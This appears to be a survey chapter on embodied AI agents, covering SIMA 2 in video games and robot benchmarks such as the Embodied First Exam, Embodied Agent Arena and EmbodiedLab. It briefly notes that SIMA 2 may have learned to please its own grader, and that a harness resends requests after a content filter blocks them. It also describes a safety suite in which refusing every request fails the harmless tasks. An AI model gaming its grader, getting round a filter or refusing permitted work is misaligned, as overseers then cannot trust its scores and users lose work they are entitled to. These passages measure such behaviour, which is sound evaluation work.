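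### SIMA 2: a Gemini that trained to act

Fable 5 still had time to think between button presses. Most 3D games don't give the player that time, and the player also has to aim a camera. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA, the Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent, to follow everyday-language instructions such as "go to the campfire" in many different games. It learned more than 600 such skills but could not reason or reply in words. Its successor, SIMA 2, came out in November 2025.

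*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that receives a stream of video frames and a written instruction. The agent writes text that software converts into actions on 96 keyboard keys and a mouse. It can also write out its reasoning or talk to the user. It receives no data from inside the game, and the paper cites Hershey's Claude project as an example of an agent that does receive such data.

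The starting point was Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model that responds quickly. Training had two stages:

1. **Copying.** The model learned to produce a person's actions from the frames and the instruction. Most of the data consisted of people playing. Some of them played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others played in pairs, in which one person gave live instructions and the other carried them out, so that each instruction came before the actions it caused. Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings. The team also mixed in Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its general abilities.
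2. **Trial and error.** The model then practised tasks that software could check, each with a saved starting point and an instruction, and received a reward for success.

The ten training games included No Man's Sky, Valheim, Satisfactory and three research environments. A few recorded steps contained no action, so that the agent would learn to stand still once it had finished. Some tests also counted an attempt as a failure if the agent kept acting after completing the task. GPT-6 Astra lost points on SCOPER-bench for a similar reason.

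### Results beside SIMA 1 and people

On new tasks in the training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. It was still well behind them at combat and gathering resources. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, requires approaching from downwind and then reacting in a split second.

The comparison with humans depends partly on time limits. A few tasks allowed only three seconds, and people often ran out of time because they weren't yet paying attention or the connection was slow. The SIMA Team also reports human scores without the limits, and these are higher, especially in combat. SIMA 2's lead over SIMA 1 doesn't have this problem, because both agents faced the same limits.

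The team tested SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 on two games that were not used in training, ASKA (a Viking survival game from 2024) and Minecraft (50 tasks from the MineDojo set). SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten points in each game. SIMA 1 could do only two of the Minecraft tasks, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26.

The team also recruited people who had played other video games but not these two. On their first attempts, these players completed about 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that SIMA 2 is approaching human performance in a new game, but cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, because people usually failed by running out of time, while the agent usually failed by exploring badly. ASKA is the better test of an unfamiliar game, because Gemini's training data includes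 a great deal about Minecraft, which gave SIMA 2 an advantage there.

### Learning from its own play

The SIMA Team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks that seemed achievable from the current position. SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

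On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, SIMA 2 at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average passed that of people with hours of experience in the game. The same kind of model gave the rewards during practice and the scores afterwards, so part of this gain could come from SIMA 2 learning what that kind of model scores highly. A separate test in ASKA mostly avoids this problem. A person told each agent what to do next, and the version that had practised got much further through the game's stages than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour.

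SIMA 2 also practised in worlds that Genie 3, another Google model, generated as SIMA 2 moved through them. After practising in city scenes, it improved on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, without having practised in those scenes.

SIMA 2's stated limits are mostly about longer tasks. It has trouble with goals that need many steps of reasoning and checking, and it remembers only a short stretch of play because a longer memory would slow its responses. It also has difficulty with precise control and with understanding cluttered 3D scenes. Google DeepMind's announcement of *SIMA 2* (2025) lists the same problems.

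### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

The SIMA Team also tested Gemini models without the gameplay training on the same automatically checked tasks in the ten training environments. Flash-Lite completed 3.2% and Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2, which is Flash-Lite with the training, did far better than the larger Pro without it. But the training lowered its scores relative to the original Flash-Lite by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, and they are small compared with those of some other models, which could no longer hold a conversation after similar training.

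Gemini 2.5 Pro in Zhang's harness and SIMA 2 had nearly opposite strengths. Gemini kept a plan going for hundreds of hours. After losing to one gym leader, it spent more than 24 hours training two Pokémon for the rematch and won. But the harness read the screen for it, and the game did not advance while it thought. SIMA 2 read the screen itself and played in real time, but it usually had to be given its next goal. A person supplied the goals in ASKA and in The Gunk, an adventure game in which SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes.

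The SIMA Team concluded that models do not learn competent control from training on text and images alone. This was true of the Gemini models it tested in 2025, but later evidence is mixed. Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of MineExplorer's single tasks from images. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that Astra finished the 3D puzzle game at a cost of $571 in model use. As with Pokémon, how much that run shows about control depends on what the model could see and what commands it could give. In LiveCraft, perception and low-level control still limited agents.

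Some systems combine the two kinds of model. The SIMA Team had Gemini Pro periodically watch the recent video, send instructions to SIMA 2 and write a summary for its own next turn. Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, the two models collected the wood and stone, found the right menu and built it. This setup partly makes up for SIMA 2's short memory, though one campfire is weak evidence about long games.

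A model trained to act can also gain from a better harness. In *KPHarness* (2026), the acting model stays unchanged while a second model, which can read images, studies its attempts and rewrites the harness for each task. Across 149 Minecraft tasks, the acting model completed more with the rewritten harnesses than it did alone or with a fixed harness. Such a model's score therefore depends partly on the software around it.

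## The Embodied First Exam: the same robot tasks under easier and harder conditions

Most of the game runs differed in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show how much each kind of help mattered. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the same robot tasks under easier and harder conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 tasks when it could read the simulator's exact state and restart without limit, but only 30% of them when it had just the robot's sensors and usually one try.

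The exam, from November 2026, has 1,156 simulated tasks and 47 kinds of robot, from single arms to humanoids and drones. It groups related tasks into 35 suites. Wang and colleagues adapted 26 suites from existing benchmarks, including household activities from BEHAVIOR-1K. They built the other nine, in which robots untie knots, assemble IKEA furniture, copy calligraphy and play badminton.

### Three ways to control a robot

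The exam tests coding agents. Each consists of a model in a general harness, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, that lets it write and run programs. The agent receives an instruction and the robot's control interface, and chooses how to produce the movements:

- It can steer directly, sending a short series of movements and looking at the result before it sends more.
- It can write a program that controls the robot, as in Code as Policies.
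- It can train a neural network in simulation and let the network control the robot.

### Three settings

| | Privileged | Standard | Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | The exact state of every object | Camera and depth images, joint readings | Same as Standard |
| Resets | Unlimited | None, except in nine suites that allow 3 to 50 | Same as Standard |
| While the agent thinks | The simulator waits | The simulator waits | The simulator keeps running, sometimes slowed down |
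| What counts | A recording of the robot's movements, replayed in a fresh simulator | The live attempt | The live attempt |

Each task has the same starting scene, success rule and time limit in every setting. In the Privileged Setting, the agent practises in its own copy of the simulator and then submits a recording for replay. Moving an object directly in that copy does not help the agent, because the replay contains only the robot's movements.

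In one BEHAVIOR-1K task, a wheeled robot with two arms has to carry three sheets of plywood in from the garden. In the Privileged Setting, Claude Opus 5.5 tested each stage separately and reset the simulator when the robot fell over. Opus's recording passed after 72 minutes. In the Standard Setting, Opus picked up two sheets and then drove the robot backwards and sideways in a single command without checking the cameras. The robot hit a curb and tipped over.

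### The core set and the scores

Wang and colleagues report scores on a core set of 456 hard tasks. They left out tasks they judged easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same family as Astra, had already solved, but kept every task that a suite's creators asked to keep. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on the whole exam. The selection may also put Astra at a disadvantage, because it removed tasks that suit OpenAI's models and kept tasks that might be easy for Claude or Gemini.

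Each agent attempted each test once. These are the five best of the eight agents:

| Agent | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391) | Realtime (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity CLI | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro in Claude Code | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Antigravity CLI | 6.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% |

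The columns cover different tasks. On the 391 tasks with both a Privileged and a Standard test, Astra solved 303 in the Privileged Setting and 116, or about 30%, in the Standard Setting. It failed 191 of those 303 in the Standard Setting and solved only four tasks in the Standard Setting alone. Its overall Standard score is a little higher than 30% because it also solved 37 of the 65 tasks that have no Privileged version.

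Gemini 4 Argon's Privileged score probably understates what the model can do. Google's content filter cut off 108 of its roughly 220 failed Privileged attempts, and its harness ends the session when that happens.

Opus and Gemini together solved 64 Standard tests that Astra failed. Some of these may be luck, since each agent had one attempt.

### Exact state or another try?

The Privileged Setting gives an agent both better information and more chances. To separate their effects, Wang and colleagues ran Astra again under Standard conditions and added one kind of help at a time. The first was a command that returned the position, size and speed of every object, but not the goal or whether the agent had reached it. The second was unlimited resets, with the ability to save and restore the simulator's state.

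| What Astra had | All 391 tasks | The 50 of these tested in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 28% | 30% |
| Exact state added | 45% | 38% |
| Resets and saved states added | 53% | 64% |
| Both added | 68% | 80% |
| Privileged Setting | 77% | 84% |

The starting point is 28% instead of 30% because this experiment used the Realtime version of 50 tasks where timing is essential.

Resets helped more than exact state, largely because Astra could save its progress. With resets, 14% of its successes came on the first try and 66% in attempts that started from a saved state.

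A simple calculation shows why saving matters. Suppose a task has five stages and the agent completes each one 80% of the time. It then finishes the task 33% of the time. If it may start the whole task again once, it finishes 55% of the time. If it may instead return to the moment before any stage it failed and retry that stage once, it finishes 82% of the time. (This assumes that the tries are independent and that the agent notices each failure.)

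The two kinds of help also worked on different problems. Wang and colleagues sorted Astra's failures by the stage at which it went wrong. Precise stages need a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object. Coarse stages include grasping an object, putting it in a container and opening a door. The table gives the share of these failures that Astra solved in each later run:

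| What Astra had | Failures at precise stages (91) | Failures at coarse stages (97) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 19% | 14% |
| Exact state | 21% | 34% |
| Resets and saved states | 36% | 44% |
| Both | 47% | 67% |

The first row shows roughly what a second attempt achieves by luck, although the interface in that run also stopped telling Astra when it had succeeded. Compared with that row, exact state helped at coarse stages but made almost no difference at precise ones.

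This is plausible for a task like putting a key in a lock. With exact state, the agent knows where the lock is, but not how the key will shift in the gripper when it touches the metal. The agent can find that out by pushing, but a bad push may drop the key, and without resets the agent has to continue from there. Under Standard conditions, Opus dropped the key at least nine times, and its best insertion was about 9 mm off.

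Exact state information added 17 points in the Embodied First Exam. On SCOPER-bench, where scripted software moved the objects, a list of true object states added only 2.1. An agent that has to steer the arm itself benefits more from knowing where things are.

The gain from resets is weaker evidence of how a robot would do in a home, where a person can put a dropped key back on the table but can't return the robot to the moment before it dropped the key. In most suites the interface reports a success, so an agent with unlimited resets can keep trying until it is told it has passed. Its 53% is therefore more comparable to Reflexion's score over 12 trials of ALFWorld than to the chance of getting a chore right when someone asks.

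Even with both kinds of help, Astra scored 9 points lower than in the Privileged setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arises because that setting also lets the agent advance the physics one step at a time and call planning functions from the original benchmarks.

### When the world does not wait

Fifty-four tasks, mostly sports and catching, had both a Standard test, in which the simulator waited for the agent, and a Realtime test, in which it kept running. Astra solved 23 of the Standard tests and 17 of the Realtime tests, while Opus fell from 10 to 4 and Gemini from 15 to 5. The share of tasks that no agent solved rose from 50% in the Standard tests to 63% in the Realtime tests.

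Time pressure also changes how agents work. In a sample of 1,489 attempts across all settings, agents steered the robot directly in 61% of Standard attempts but wrote programs in 97% of Realtime attempts, because objects such as a shuttlecock keep moving while the model reasons. In one badminton match, Astra wrote a program that located the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. Astra won 11–4, reading the program's records and improving it whenever play paused.

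Pausing the simulator doesn't give the arm more time to move during a fast task. In one task, the robot catches a ball in a cup, pours it into a slot and catches it again after it rolls down and bounces off a ramp. All eight agents failed the Standard version, seven of them at the second catch. Opus worked out that it could catch the ball only between about 1.3 and 1.6 seconds after the ball left the cup. Straightening the cup after pouring took about 1.4 seconds.

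Agents chose the third approach, training a network, in only six of the 1,489 sampled attempts. Many Privileged tests supplied a graphics processor to run the simulator, but their instructions did not name a training library. A soccer match shows what training could add. Two humanoid robots need a way of walking before they can play, and Wang and colleagues offered the match with and without a graphics processor and a training library. In the Standard and Realtime settings, agents with these tools trained a network by trial and error in 17 of 20 attempts and won four. Agents without them did not train a network or win in any of their 20 attempts. Astra won 10–8 with a trained network. With a hand-written gait it lost 3–13, and its robots fell 59 times.

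The instructions also differed, since only one version suggested training a walking policy. One match therefore can't show which part of the extra help mattered.

### Where attempts fail

To find out where attempts go wrong, Wang and colleagues divided 427 of the core tasks into stages. If a robot has to store a tomato in a closed fridge, for example, opening the door is the first stage, getting the tomato inside is the second and shutting the door is the third. For most of the attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol watched replays, read the records and marked the stage at which the attempt failed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the rest and reviewed every label.

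When two of the three strongest agents failed the same Standard test, they failed at the same stage 56% of the time on average, compared with 31% expected by chance. Long tasks therefore often have one or two hard steps among several easier ones, so calculations that assume every step is equally reliable can be misleading.

In 65% of the Standard tests that had a single most common failure stage, agents failed most often at the first stage. The five weaker agents were more likely than the three strongest to fail without touching the object they needed to.

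The failure rate of a stage is the share of attempts reaching it that fail there:

| Stage | Privileged | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a door or lid | 5% | 9% |
| Placing an object | 23% | 35% |
| Opening a door or lid | 29% | 47% |
| Catching an object | 18% | 57% |
| Assembling parts | 34% | 80% |

These rates come from comparisons within suites, but the different kinds of stage occur in different suites and with different robots, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the movement itself. The labels also don't distinguish a wrong estimate of where something is from a badly aimed movement, because both look like a missed grasp on a replay.

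### The same model in another harness

Wang and colleagues also moved the three strongest models between harnesses. These are success rates on the 456 Standard tests:

| Model | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 22% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 29% | 25% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26% | 25% | – |

Astra leads in Codex but comes last in Claude Code. Most of its loss was already present before any reset, so poorer use of second chances in Claude Code can't be the only cause. The comparison isn't perfectly fair to Astra, because Codex and Claude Code each support only their own company's models, and an adapter had to translate the requests and adjust the system prompt. But Opus went through the same kind of translation in Codex and lost nothing.

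Gemini did best in Codex, partly because Codex resends a request when Google's filter blocks the reply. In Google's own Antigravity CLI, attempts with a blocked reply passed only 5% of the time.

### Chores with a body that can fall over

In one BEHAVIOR-1K task, the robot has to pack two apple halves, a sandwich and a cookie into a lunch box, then add a bottle of tea from the fridge. All eight agents failed it in the Standard Setting. Astra had packed the four food items after 250 seconds, but the robot tipped over while moving empty-handed to the fridge. Gemini packed the same four in 85 seconds, then opened a tall dark cabinet that it had mistaken for the fridge. Kimi packed two items, and the other four weaker agents packed none.

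Astra's plan was fine, but the attempt failed because the robot fell. That can't happen in ALFRED, where software moves the agent from square to square. Loss of balance was a factor in 35% of the BEHAVIOR-1K failures that Wang and colleagues analysed. It can happen even in the Privileged Setting, which provides exact information. There, Astra spent 62 minutes placing two plates on a table and then tipped the robot over against the kitchen island.

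Picking up a mug takes one command in ALFRED. In the exam, Gemini 4 Argon measured a mug with three depth cameras and found it was 9 cm across, wider than the gripper could open. The model then put one finger of the gripper inside the mug, gripped the wall at the rim and moved the mug to the centre of the table. This took about half an hour. Astra failed the same test.

The Embodied Safety Exam, one of the new suites, has 72 tasks, 50 of them in the core set. It pairs hazardous requests, which would cause harm if carried out literally, with harmless requests of the same kind. An agent has to refuse the hazardous requests and complete the harmless ones, and the hazard may be hidden or appear only partway through the task. Success depends on what physically happens in the simulator. An agent that refuses everything fails every harmless task, a weakness that RoboHarm's count of refusals would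 not detect.

Opus or Gemini solved 13 of the 50 safety tests that Astra failed, more than in any other suite. In about a quarter of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agent broke a rule of the task. Many of the others were ordinary handling errors. For example, all eight agents failed at the second jar when the task was to put three spice jars on a tray. A low score on this suite therefore doesn't mean that an agent carried out dangerous requests.

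### The Embodied Agent Arena

About a third of the 1,000 cases in the Embodied Agent Arena (October 2026) test planning and manipulation. In the other 660, an agent answers questions about fixed images, such as how far a camera has moved, which object is closer or where to grip a tool. Huang and colleagues drew the cases from 32 existing benchmarks and added a new set of geometry questions.

Scores on the spatial questions were a poor guide to scores on the planning and manipulation tasks. Qwen3.8 Max, from Alibaba, answered 68.9% of the spatial questions correctly, about the same as Astra's 69.4%. But it completed only 36.9% of the planning tasks, compared with Astra's 80.3%, and 9.3% of the manipulation tasks, compared with Astra's 41.8%.

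The planning tasks included 20 from ALFRED. Astra completed 15 (75%) and Gemini 4 Argon completed 14 (70%). Both rates are higher than ESCAPE's 61% on ALFRED's own test, but the agents could call ready-made functions for searching, navigating and handling objects, and 20 tasks is a small sample.

In manipulation tasks, agents often started well but didn't finish. Tasks from CALVIN have five goals to complete in a row. Five of the models reached the first goal in seven or eight of their ten attempts, but Astra, the best finisher among them, completed all five goals in three of its ten. Fixing faulty code rarely led to success. A program crashed at some point in 65 of the 100 CALVIN attempts across all ten models. The agent later got its code running in 62 of these, but completed all five goals in only three.

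In Huang and colleagues' results, the ranking depends on the mix of tasks. Opus 5.5 narrowly beat Gemini 4 Argon on manipulation, but 50 of the 182 tasks came from RoboTwin, a source that suited Opus. When each of the 13 sources counts equally, Gemini leads 47.4% to 44.5%.

### EmbodiedLab: experiments instead of chores

*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to measure an unknown quantity, such as the concentration of an acid or the focal length of a lens, using a simulated robot arm at a laboratory bench. In a manipulation test, by contrast, the instruction describes the finished scene. In *EmbodiedLab*, the agent chooses the method, operates the apparatus, reads the dials through three cameras and submits one answer. The answer must be accurate and based on readings the agent took, and the agent must leave the bench tidy. The value changes each time, so a model can't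 answer from memory.

In 30 of the 35 experiments the agent measures or predicts something, and in the other five it has to build or tune something as well as it can, such as a bridge that carries a heavy load. Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the experiments, Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%. The other four agents succeeded on at most 8.6%.

Gao and colleagues then took over parts of the work on five of the experiments:

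| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the apparatus and read it, with the method supplied | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the apparatus, with every operation done for it | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Only read the apparatus | 80% | 70% | 40% |

The models could already work out how to do the experiments, since supplying the method made no difference. Supplying the movements raised their success rate from near zero to more than half. The last row is lower than the one above it because agents followed the written method too rigidly, for example by reading a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. Given the readings from 27 experiments as text, all three models calculated at least 96% of the answers correctly.

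Giving the agents accurate depth measurements, exact obstacle positions and software that planned collision-free paths for the arm changed each agent's success rate by at most 10 points, because most failures came in gripping and placing objects. Four weaker agents gained 10 to 27 points when they could call ready-made grasping and placing skills, but none caught up with Opus.

Some failures were unrelated to the arm. In 80% of attempts at the five building and tuning experiments, the agent tested at most one design. In about half of their failed attempts, the strongest agents took enough readings but then made a mistake, such as misreading a digit or leaving the bench untidy.

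### Where the three tests agree

| Model | Exam, Standard | Arena, manipulation | EmbodiedLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 41.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 47.8% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 44.0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% | 20.9% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 3.7% | 9.3% | 2.9% |

Astra, Opus and Gemini are far ahead of DeepSeek and Qwen in every test that included them. The order of the top three is less certain. Astra leads the exam only in its own harness, and Opus leads the Arena only under one way of counting. In EmbodiedLab, Opus leads Astra by two experiments out of 35.

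The tests also all show that precise manipulation is hard. In the exam, exact state barely helped at precise stages, and in EmbodiedLab, accurate depth made little difference to gripping and placing. In the Arena, Opus could pick up a cube, stack it on another and place a sphere in a bin, but it couldn't insert a peg or plug in a charger, which had to be within 5 mm of the right position.

### What all three still simulate

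Software determines what happens when a gripper touches an object, and it sometimes makes grasping easier. In the exam's knot and rope tasks, a grasped object attaches rigidly to the gripper and slips only when the pull exceeds about 60 newtons, roughly the weight of 6 kg. BEHAVIOR-1K also assists the robot's grasps, but the exam's suite for robot hands provides no such help, so the difficulty of holding an object varies between suites.

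The sensors are simulated too. Even in the Standard Setting, the agent receives depth images and the exact calibration of each camera, which the owner of a real robot would have to measure. EmbodiedLab calculates its circuits, lenses and chemical reactions from standard formulas and draws the results on simulated dials, with some noise. The Arena uses some real photographs for its questions, but all of its manipulation tasks run in simulators, with the helpers that the original benchmarks supplied. In RoboCasa, the agent can look up where a cabinet is and where to touch it.

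A simulator also records whether the tomato is in the fridge, but with a physical robot somebody has to check. Wang and colleagues say that agents could use the Standard interface on real hardware once there is a way to judge the outcome. They have tried this once, in a game where two agents used a physical arm to guide a loop along a wire without touching it. Astra's earlier trials with a physical arm followed the same pattern as the simulated tests. It could drop a block into a bowl but rarely fitted a puzzle piece into its slot.
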